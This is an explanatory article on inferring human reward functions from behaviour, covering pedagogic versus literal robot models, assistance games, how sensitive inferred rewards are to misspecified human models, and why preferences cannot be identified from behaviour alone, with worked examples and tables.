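R₀(r | d) ∝ H₀(d | r)

The *pedagogic human* favours demonstrations that lead the literal robot to the right answer:

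H₁(d | r) ∝ R₀(r | d)^α

The *pedagogic robot* assumes a pedagogic human:

R₁(r | d) ∝ H₁(d | r)

The exponent α, which comes from Ho and colleagues, measures how determined the teacher is. When the grass is fine, a teacher with α = 1 walks on it 75% of the time, and one with α = 3 walks on it 96% of the time. As α grows, this approaches 100%, which is how the teacher in the park example behaves. Other researchers call the pedagogic robot "pragmatic", the linguists' term for the same kind of inference.

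### Showing and doing

Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach like this. In their first experiment, 59 people moved across a small grid with three possible goals. One group had to reach a stated goal, and the other had to show a partner where it was. Arriving at the goal was enough to reveal it, but people in the showing group still tended to choose a route that ruled out the other goals. For the two goals where the choice of route could do this, they took such a route on 61% of trials, compared with 35% for the other group. Some people in the showing group also swerved on the way to the third goal, which the model did not predict.

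The second experiment used grids with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per visit, so there were eight possible reward functions. People doing the task took short routes to the end. People showing it made detours over several safe colours, and some went round in loops. The showing group revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the doing group. Extra steps on safe tiles lost no points, so the two groups earned about the same score.

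Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task. The algorithm learned the rewards more accurately from the people who were showing. A literal robot can therefore benefit from teaching even though its model of people doesn't account for it.

### A game that rewards teaching

Assistance games explain why someone would teach a robot even if she cared only about the result. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced these games under the name in its title. The rules don't require teaching, but the human has a reason to teach because she and the robot share a reward, so both gain when the robot learns what she wants.

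In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this as her best effort would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

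The same calculation shows that she should make one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 0.45 and 0.55. Someone ignoring the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that they are just performing the task well. But *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that performing a task well may be easier than teaching it well, because a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns.

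In simulations with 500 random reward functions, a robot using maximum entropy IRL did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after expert demonstrations. Teaching worked best when the robot expected moderate noise. A robot that expected near-perfect behaviour was hard to teach, because many reward functions then predicted the same route.

That robot did not know that anyone was teaching it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a person and a robot that each take the other into account. In its simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects her to be informative infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup. With four possible recipes and β = 5, pairs that reasoned this way cooked the right meal 97% of the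 time, compared with 46% for standard IRL. At β = 1, the figures fell to 29% and 24%.

No real people took part, and the simulated person followed exactly the model the robot assumed. A real person and robot would also have to agree on what each signal means. Fisac and colleagues note that a person could press a red button to ask for either the red object or the blue one, as long as both sides expect the same convention.

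### Which mistake is worse?

A robot often can't know whether someone is teaching it. Milli and Dragan compare the two ways of getting this wrong, and their proof takes three lines. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that human H and robot R share. Each robot does as well as possible with the human it assumes. The pedagogic human need not be a perfect teacher, but she must do at least as well with the literal robot as the literal human does. Then:

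U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best robot for H₁

U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ suits R₀ at least as well as H₀ does

U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best robot for H₀

A robot that interprets a teacher's behavior literally never does worse than one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. Milli and Dragan therefore suggest that it may be safer to assume people are literal.

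The ranking doesn't establish that on its own. Suppose the robot in the park has to cross after watching the person. Cutting across the grass is worth 4 if the grass is fine and −4 if it isn't. Going round is worth 0. The robot can also ask first, at a cost of 1. If the person walked on the grass, both robots cut across. If the person took the pavement, the literal robot asks, while the pedagogic robot feels no need to ask and goes round. Their average payoffs are:

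| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| The person is teaching | 1.5 | 2 |
| The person is just walking | 1.25 | 1 |

The theorem compares the 1.5 with the 1, but designers choose only the robot, so they need to compare the two numbers in each row. Reading a teacher literally loses 0.5, while treating an ordinary walker as a teacher loses 0.25. In this example, the pedagogic robot is therefore the better choice if more than a third of people teach. The theorem guarantees that a mistaken assumption never helps, but it doesn't determine which of the two losses is larger.

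### People who were told to teach

Milli and Dragan's stronger evidence for the literal robot comes from real people. They had each robot guess the reward function from the demonstrations in Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment, which had 60 recruits and eight reward functions. For the two human models, they used the settings that previous work had found to match these demonstrations best.

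As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were teaching, where the theory had predicted it would do worse. That difference was not statistically significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the real teachers with simulated ones who followed the teaching model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better, so the unexpected result came from how real teachers differed from the model.

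One difference is that some of the people asked to teach hardly did. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were just doing the task. In a simulation where 70% of people taught and the rest didn't, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed.

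This explains only part of the result. Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would have beaten the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify. They think these unknown differences are the best reason to prefer the literal robot. That seems reasonable for this game, although one experiment can't show that unknown differences will generally favour the literal robot.

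To allow for people who teach only some of the time, Milli and Dragan tried a mixture model, in which each action follows the teaching model with probability α (not the exponent α above) and the literal model otherwise. The best α for the group was 0.5. Even a mixture with 1% of one model and 99% of the other predicted people's actions far better than either model alone. But using the mixture did not make the pedagogic robot's reward guesses more accurate.

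### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan use a nine-item dataset to show that a model that predicts behaviour better can even make inference worse. Their example is abstract, but we can imagine the items as nine guests in a kitchen. Of the three who want tea, two reach for the teabags and one for the kettle. Of the six who want coffee, two reach for the kettle and four for the coffee jar. A robot starts with even odds on tea and coffee for each guest, and has two models to choose from.

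| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tea drinkers: teabags, kettle, jar | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Coffee drinkers: teabags, kettle, jar | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |
| Probability of all nine actions, given the drinks | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |
| Probability of all nine drinks, given the actions | 0.125 | 0.148 |

Model 1 matches the guests' behaviour exactly, and gives their actions four times the probability that Model 2 does. But the robot needs to infer drinks from actions. The teabags and the jar give the drink away under both models, so only the three guests who reached for the kettle matter. Model 1 gives each of them a 1/2 chance of wanting either drink, so the probability of getting all three right is (1/2)³, or 0.125. Model 2 gives each a 2/3 chance of wanting coffee. One of them wants tea and two want coffee, so the probability is (1/3) × (2/3)², or 0.148. (The paper prints the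 last exponent as 3, which would reverse the conclusion.)

Model 2 does better because it makes up for the robot's bad prior. Twice as many guests want coffee as tea, but the robot starts with even odds. If it started with the right odds, Model 1 would also give the guests at the kettle a 2/3 chance of wanting coffee, and would score 0.148 too. No other model could then do better on these guests. So the example doesn't show that a perfect model of humans can hurt a robot whose other assumptions are right.

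Even when the prior is right, one imperfect model can predict behavior better than another but infer rewards less accurately. Suppose one model predicts exactly how fast people walk but predicts their routes poorly, and another does the reverse. If speed has nothing to do with what people want, the first model may predict more of their behavior but reveal less about their rewards. The mixture model could have improved its predictions in a similar way, though Milli and Dragan's results don't show whether it did.

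In practice, better human models usually seem to help. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that errors in the inferred reward fell across several environments and biases as the human model came closer to the person's real behaviour.

### When people have no other reason to act

The case for assuming that people teach looks much stronger when they give a machine examples. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020) asked 48 people to get two robots to reproduce patterns on a grid. People placed symbols one at a time, and after each one the robot showed its best guess. The literal robot treated every pattern that fitted the symbols as equally likely. Among these, the pedagogic robot favoured patterns that a helpful person would have illustrated with those symbols.

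People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pedagogic robot, and 77% found it easier to work with. It could infer the size of a pattern from the pattern's corners, while people often had to mark the empty squares outside as well for the literal robot. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) describes a similar difference when people taught a program to recognise strings of text. People had to give the literal program examples of what *not* to match, which they found hard, but could teach the pedagogic one using only examples of what to match.

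In both studies people could see the machine's guesses and adapt to it. To separate the person's behaviour from the machine's interpretation, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*, replayed the recorded examples to both kinds of machine. The figures are the shares of attempts in which the machine found the right answer:

| Task | Machine the person was addressing | Literal reading | Pedagogic reading |
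|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns | Literal | 64% | 75% |
| Grid patterns | Pedagogic | 15% | 92% |
| Strings of text | Literal | 28% | 88% |
| Strings of text | Pedagogic | 13% | 82% |

The pedagogic reading did better in every row, even for people who had been addressing a literal machine. The results also reverse Milli and Dragan's ranking. On grid patterns, a literal reading of examples meant for a pedagogic machine succeeded 15% of the time, while a pedagogic reading of examples meant for a literal machine succeeded 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only if a teacher suits the literal robot at least as well as a literal person does. People addressing the pedagogic machine could stop as soon as it understood, which often left too few examples for a literal one.

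People's reasons for acting probably explain much of the difference from the coloured tiles. People place symbols on a practice grid only to tell the robot something. In the tile game, people who were asked to teach also earned points from their own moves, so any step could be a lesson, an attempt to score or both.

Teaching also helped in experiments with artificial teachers and learners when data was scarce. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), a single score combined how often the learner identified the right goal and how often it reached that goal. With 100 demonstrations per goal, an ordinary demonstrator and a literal learner scored 0.15. Replacing the demonstrator with a teacher raised the score to 0.31, and also replacing the literal learner with a pedagogic one raised it to 0.62. These teachers taught as their designers intended,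 an assumption that failed for the people in the tile game.

### When the literal robot can't be corrected

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies to Milli and Dragan, arguing that a literal robot can leave people unable to correct it. In its example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build a shape, and each has one block left. The shape is either wide, with both blocks on the side, or tall, with one on the side and one on top, placed in either order.

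Suppose the robot starts 80% sure that the person wants the tall shape, but she wants the wide one. She puts her block on the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have done that half the time, so the literal robot's belief in the wide shape rises only from 20% to 33%. The robot then puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had started on top, the robot would have put its block on the side, which also completes the tall shape. Raising β doesn't help, because putting a block on the side would still be a perfectly good start to the tall shape.

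A pedagogic robot avoids this problem by taking into account that she could have started on top. That would have been the clearest way to ask for the tall shape, so the robot interprets a block on the side as a request for the wide one. If the teacher is perfectly rational, the robot builds the right shape whatever it believed at first.

The pedagogic robot is less accurate, however, when people aren't teaching. Suppose that 80% of people want the tall shape. The literal robot always builds it, so it is right 80% of the time whether or not people teach. The pedagogic robot is always right with teachers, but it is right only 60% of the time with people who place blocks without thinking about the robot, because half of those who want the tall shape start on the side. It is therefore more accurate overall than the literal robot only if more than half of people teach. The paper's answer is that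 the pedagogic robot gives people more control over the outcome even when its model of them is inaccurate. That control is most useful to someone who knows how the robot will interpret her first block.

### Language models as teachers and pupils

Research on language models and teaching has so far focused more on how they teach than on whether they recognise teaching. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) showed language models the path a learner had taken through a network with rewards along the way. Each language model then had to reveal one link that would help the learner find a better path. Most of the language models' choices best fit a model of a teacher who works out which links the learner doesn't know about. Prompts that encouraged this kind of reasoning did not reliably improve their later teaching.

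A language model that can teach may not notice when someone is teaching it. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) describes a test of whether it notices, in which the model plays a translation student. A teacher either corrects the model's translation on purpose or accidentally reveals their own version, and the test measures the difference in how much the model revises its work in the two cases.

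## How wrong can the human model be before the inferred reward is wrong?

An observer can be wrong about whether someone is teaching, which options they noticed, how they discount the future or how often they make mistakes. Testing how well the observer's model predicts behavior can miss these errors, because a model can predict well and still be wrong about what people want.

Steinhardt and Evans (2017, AI Alignment Forum) give the example of someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if it wrongly predicts two days off along the way, its accuracy drops to 98% and the first model fits better. The first model's mistake shows only when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears,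 that model predicts that the person will ignore it and carry on with the task.

Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to expect the correct model to better predict the details of how someone works, because those details show where the work is leading. But they point out that a similar expectation had failed in language modelling. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, yet models built on trees had predicted the next word less well than models that ignored this structure.

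In another simulation, an observer watched someone who had nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and left it until the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or never. An observer that assumed rational choice plus random noise was confident after six days that she didn't care about finishing. When she did the work on day nine, this observer attributed all her behavior to heavy noise and returned to roughly its starting estimate of how much she cared. An observer that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

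More varied data would expose only some of these mistakes. Suppose Bob would keep smoking even if a treatment that worked for everyone became available, perhaps because he expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking then predicts his behaviour accurately in many real and hypothetical situations. Steinhardt and Evans think that people reject this theory because of what they know about addiction, which is hard to state as a formal assumption.

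So accurate predictions don't prove that a human model is correct, and no human model will be perfect. The important question is whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Two groups of researchers have studied this mathematically and reached very different conclusions.

### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, considers an observer who picks the single reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. It measures the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the person's actual choices, of

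log(true probability of the choice / assumed probability of the choice)

This is zero when the human model is exactly right. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters, which are the numbers that define a reward function.

Their first theorem applies to any task with a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any recording, there is a possible person whose policy is as close to the model as we like and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for that person is more than half the largest possible.

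In their example, people choose a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ is near 1 for someone who likes high numbers and near 0 for someone who likes low ones. An observer sees a choice of 1 and infers a θ near 1. But the person might have a θ near 0 and a quirk that makes numbers extremely close to 1 a billion times more likely than the model predicts. If the quirk covers only a trillionth of the range, it affects fewer than one choice in a thousand, so the person's policy hardly differs from the model.

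Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and think it unlikely in practice. The quirk has to apply to exactly the action the observer happened to record, and this person would almost never choose a number slightly further from 1. A second recording would probably look quite different.

Their second theorem rules such quirks out by assumption, and gives a bound:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

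The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least c, so it has a single peak. In Hong and colleagues' example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them prefer vanilla.

With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing the average log-probability that the assumed model gives the person's actions under two rewards, the true one and the best-fitting one. At the true reward, this average is lower than a perfect model's by exactly the KL divergence, so the best-fitting reward can raise it by at most that amount. But if the two rewards are a distance d apart, the curvature of the average log-probability means that the best-fitting reward must raise it by at least (c/2) × d². Hence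 d² is at most 2/c times the divergence. This argument needs the curvature condition only for the assumed model, which a designer can check, although the theorem also imposes it on the person.

The size of c matters a great deal. Suppose that a loaf is worth 6 to Ana and the observer uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, which predicts that she will walk home by the high street on 88% of evenings. If she does so on 80%, the observer infers that a loaf is worth 5.4. When the observer considers only values from 2 to 8, c is 0.018, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 1.7, compared with the actual error of 0.6.

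Suppose that a loaf is worth 14 to her. The rule predicts that she walks through the park one evening in 22,000, but she gets distracted and does so one evening in 50. The observer infers a value of 7.9, little more than half the true value, even though the model was wrong about only 2 evenings in 100. If the observer's range includes 14, c is about 0.00005, so the guarantee is almost useless. When someone's choices barely respond to a change in reward, a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward.

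Log-concavity can also fail completely, because the best plan may change as the reward changes. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also assume that only one reward function fits best and that an observer with the correct human model would find the true reward from the available data, so the theorem does not cover ambiguity or sampling error.

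### Lava, landers and ten people

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the second theorem's result holds for ordinary biases. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated that risk, and others were short-sighted. The observer assumed the person was noisily optimal. In every grid, the error in the inferred value was small when the KL divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

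The results were similar in the game Lunar Lander, where the unknown was the landing pad's position. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways or had not finished learning to play.

For a test with real people, the researchers recorded ten players and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the observer a series of models that mixed near-perfect play with the imitation. The larger the imitation's share, the more accurately the observer inferred the position of the pad.

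This is encouraging, but the experiments were easy in two ways. Each had only one unknown number, with a fixed meaning and scale. The mixtures also moved straight towards the players' real behaviour, so every improvement helped with the actions that mattered. Real models often improve in one respect while staying wrong in another, like the model that predicts walking speed well but routes badly.

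The experiments are also stronger evidence than the theory. Hong and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most proportional to the error in the person's discount rate or in their beliefs about the world. But in the grid worlds, the multiplier for false beliefs is at least 75,000, so the bound allows enormous errors that did not occur in the experiments.

### Which errors do no harm?

In 2023, Skalse and Abate asked the stricter question of which errors in the human model still leave the inferred reward correct, given unlimited data. They first had to decide when two reward functions are equivalent. They proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes can turn one into the other.

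The simplest change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. For example, Ana could receive 5 extra for reaching the bakery and lose 5 when she leaves. Without discounting, the total reward for every complete walk home stays the same. The last change moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average the same, such as by making an early bus more pleasant and a late one correspondingly worse.

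This definition of robustness compares the model the observer assumes with the one the person follows. The assumed model is robust to the person's if, whenever the two produce the same policy, they do so from equivalent reward functions. The assumed model must also be able to produce every policy the person might follow, and when that model is correct, the observer must infer a reward function equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

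| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any pattern in which the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Assuming that the human is perfectly optimal works badly because every possible set of best actions corresponds to some reward function, so the observer interprets any mistake as a different preference. Even if the human makes no mistakes, the observer cannot recover their full preference ranking.

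Boltzmann rationality tolerates far more. Ana's noise can be Gumbel or Gaussian, and she can be careful at one corner and careless at the next, as long as she takes the best action most often in every situation. Bob doesn't meet this condition, nor does someone who usually gives in to temptation or someone who follows the soft policy of maximum causal entropy. Suppose one street has a single shop worth 1 to that last person and another has four shops worth 0 each. With β = 1, the second street has a soft value of log 4, or 1.39, so they go there more often, and an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality wrongly infers that it is their best choice.

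Knowing which policy is best may not be enough. If three routes are worth 3, 2 and 0 to someone who takes them 70%, 10% and 20% of the time, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly infer that the first route is best but wrongly rank the third above the second. If the first route is closed, that ranking will favor the worse of the remaining two.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward must respond to the scale of the reward. Otherwise we could shrink any reward function towards zero without changing the behaviour, and people would act the same way whatever they wanted. A wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward, which does not affect the ranking of policies, so it is natural for a model to tolerate this error.

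*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) sums up the 2023 result by saying that a wrong behaviour model almost always produces a wrong reward function. That summary is fair if we need the whole ranking of policies, but if we need only the best ones, it leaves out most of the errors that the Boltzmann rule can tolerate.

By either standard, none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about the effects of actions. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that small errors of this kind would do little damage, but left the question for later work.

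### Small causes, large errors

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that the inferred reward is more sensitive to errors in the human model than they had presumed. They measure how far apart two reward functions are with a metric called STARC. For each reward function, STARC finds the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and by moving reward between outcomes, then scales that to length 1. Half the distance between the two results is 0 if the original functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. A small distance limits how much anyone can lose by pursuing one reward function instead of the other.

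For the Boltzmann rule and maximum causal entropy, an error does little harm by this measure only if the person acts exactly as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward function. Villin and colleagues assume their demonstrators act this way, which covers people who are slightly mistaken about the goal of a task. A wrong discount rate does not meet this condition.

To see why, suppose that Ana discounts each step by 0.98 and the observer assumes 0.99. Take any reward function she might have, add 980 for reaching the bakery, and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. To Ana these changes cancel, because 0.98 × 1,000 = 980, so she behaves as before. At the observer's rate they add up to 980 − 990 = −10, which could make a good detour to the bakery look bad. Reversing the signs would make the detour look better by 10.

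The observer sees the same walks in all three cases, so it must infer the same reward function each time. We can choose the payments so that two of the candidate reward functions are almost exact opposites, and then the inferred one will be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. This works however close the two discount rates are. For example, if the observer had assumed a discount rate of 0.9801, payments a hundred times as large would have had the same effect.

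A false belief about the world causes the same trouble. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, on which someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move right, up and right, or down and right. Two reward functions with these numbers would lead to the same behaviour there:

| | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Moving right | 1 | −1 |
| Moving up and right | 1 | 2 |
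| Moving down and right | 1 | 2 |
| Average for trying to go right on the slippery floor | 1 | 1 |
| Result of trying to go right on a dry floor | 1 | −1 |

If the rewards for moving left mirror these, a person on the slippery floor acts the same way under A and B. On a dry floor, they would go right under A and left under B. An observer who wrongly thinks the floor is dry cannot tell from the person's behaviour which of the two opposite preferences they have.

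Small differences in behaviour can mislead an observer as well. If the high street is better than the park by 0.01, Ana takes it on 50.25% of evenings, and she takes it on 49.75% if it is worse by 0.01. These opposite preferences produce almost the same policy, so an observer who has to estimate the policy from limited data could easily confuse them.

Skalse and Abate agree that this is not very worrying by itself, because few people have rewards so close to zero. But ruling out small rewards does not solve the problem. A reward function can contain large rewards and penalties that cancel out, like those at the bakery, so that the routes still differ by only 0.01. Skalse and Abate prove that every human model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward has this weakness. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors, and that guaranteeing accurate inferences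 about real people may be too difficult to be practical.

### Why the two groups disagree

Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of Hong and colleagues' more optimistic theorem. First, the plain distance between reward parameters can mislead. Doubling every reward moves the parameters a long way without changing any preference, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but imply opposite preferences. Second, the theorem assumes that only one reward function fits best, which is false in most real problems. Third, it requires strong log-concavity, a condition that is hard to interpret and that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

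The first criticism is right in general but does not apply to the experiments. When the only unknown is where a landing pad is, the distance between the true and inferred positions is a meaningful measure of error. Hong and colleagues also compared parameters directly because they wanted rewards that would work in new environments, and in some environments any small error in the inferred reward can cause a large loss.

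The other two criticisms explain most of the disagreement. The Boltzmann rule predicts the same behaviour for a reward function and every shaped version of it. If the observer considers all of these, the log-probability of an action is constant along some directions in reward space, so c is zero and 2/c is infinite. The optimistic bound therefore does not apply to the problem Skalse and Abate study. It applies when the designer has reduced the reward to a few unknown numbers that can be inferred from behaviour.

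Narrowing the set of candidate rewards is risky because the true reward may be left out, but considering every possible reward is unrealistic. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which one bad pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail. Such a pair may include a reward that hardly anyone has, such as gaining 980 by entering a shop and losing 1,000 by leaving it. If the true reward is probably simple and the observer favours simple rewards, the typical error could be much smaller than the worst case.

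Large costs and benefits that nearly cancel do occur in ordinary life, usually spread over a long time. A degree takes years of work and brings benefits over decades. With a discount factor of 0.98 per step, a benefit 30 steps away counts for 26% less than with 0.99, which could easily change whether the degree seems worth taking. A slightly wrong discount factor is therefore more dangerous when a machine infers why someone is studying than when it infers why they are buying bread.

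The harm also depends on how the reward is used. If the machine plans with the same wrong discount rate in the same environment, its errors cancel, because the inferred reward reproduces the person's behaviour at that rate. The machine's best action is then whatever the person did most often. The mistake matters when the machine uses the reward in a new environment, or when someone takes it to describe what the person wants. Skalse and Abate prove that even if one of the three standard human models is exactly right, it can't guarantee the correct optimal policies once the discount rate or the workings of the environment change, unless the reward is further restricted.

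### Keeping every reward that fits

Both groups study observers who assume one pattern of human error. Kim and colleagues' method instead keeps every reward function under which each demonstrator's behavior is within a fixed limit of optimal, so adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set.

The method does not need anyone who is close to perfect. Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrators who each do part of the task well can be enough, if together they cover the ways in which a candidate reward might be wrong. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each offering a short cut. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and in the other, each knew a single different portal. The scores show how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward, so zero is ideal:

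| What the demonstrators knew | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more portal each time | Limits on shortfall | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal each time | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| A single portal each | Limits on shortfall | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| A single portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy IRL learned almost nothing from the specialists because it treated the most common behaviour as preferred, and most of them took the long way round at any given portal. The other method did well even though the researchers gave every demonstrator the same limit of 0.1.

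The difference was similar for a small language model trained on arithmetic problems from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools. The new method scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy. Giving every answer the same score would have counted as 50%.

When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. But a reward that passes such checks may still be wrong, which is the difficulty Steinhardt and Evans describe.

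The specialists in these tests also made different mistakes, so at least one of them always knew the short cut. If the demonstrators are all smokers who wish they could quit, adding more of them will not help. A tight limit on their shortfall would exclude the true reward, while a loose one would keep both the true reward and a reward that favours smoking. The method picks the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline, such as someone who acts at random, so it would choose the one that favours smoking, because smoking is how these demonstrators differ from the baseline.

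## Can the human model be learned instead of assumed?

Every method so far assumes a model of how people make mistakes, and any such model will be wrong somewhere. An alternative is to learn the model from data, but mistakes can't be observed directly. Behaviour shows only the combined result of what a person wants (the reward function) and the process that turns those wants into a policy (the planner), which includes all of the person's biases. A machine that tries to learn both will find many pairs of planner and reward function that lead to the same behaviour.

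More data would not solve this. Christiano makes the point with what he calls the easy goal inference problem, in which a machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what someone would do after any sequence of observations. The machine must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He thinks this problem is wide open, and very hard even if the person lives in a toy world and makes simple decisions. Engineers normally choose between models by their accuracy, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces that person's behavior, including the mistakes.

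Simple theories of error may be good enough for tasks like driving across town, where people behave almost rationally. Christiano doubts that they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that cognitive science will settle the matter, because the most principled answer to what the human brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what reward inference is meant to find.

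### Four accounts of one walk

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

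Suppose Ana takes the high street and buys a loaf every evening without fail. Each row below explains all of her walks:

| How she chooses | What she wants | What a machine that believed this would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best walk | Bread and short walks | Bring her bread |
| Picks the worst walk | Long walks without bread | Keep bread away from her |
| Does the same thing whatever she wants | Nothing | Nothing in particular |
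| Takes the action that is worth most at that moment | To do exactly what she already does | Keep her doing it |

Watching her in other towns would not help, because all four accounts can be extended to cover whatever she does there.

Choosing a cautious plan can't guarantee the machine a small loss either. Its loss under a reward function is how far its plan's total falls below the best possible total. If the true reward function is the opposite, its loss is how far that same total lies above the worst possible one. The two losses add up to the distance between worst and best, so at least one of them is half that distance or more. On Ana's usual rewards, the best walk is worth −8 and the worst, up the high street without buying bread, is worth −14. A machine that sends her through the park, for −10, loses 2 if she wants bread and short walks, and 4 if she wants the opposite. Armstrong and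 Mindermann take the general version of this result from earlier work on corrupted rewards.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule isn't enough to infer a person's reward function from their behavior. They measure the simplicity of each pair of human model and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

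Suppose we have the shortest program for any pair of planner and reward function that fits Ana's behaviour. A few extra instructions turn it into a program for the account in which she wants nothing. They run the original planner on the original reward function, record the resulting policy, and define a new planner that always follows it. Their length doesn't depend on how complicated Ana is. So the account in which she wants nothing is at most slightly longer than the simplest account that fits her behaviour, and the same is true of the account in which she wants to do whatever she already does. The opposite of her true pair is also about as short as the true pair, because it adds only two minus signs.

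A slight difference in length could still matter, since the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra binary digit. But which of two opposite explanations is shorter depends on the programming language, and "pick the lowest" takes no more space than "pick the highest". Control engineers routinely write programs that minimise a cost function instead of maximising a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time doesn't remove the problem. Penalising complexity in only the planner or only the reward function doesn't either.

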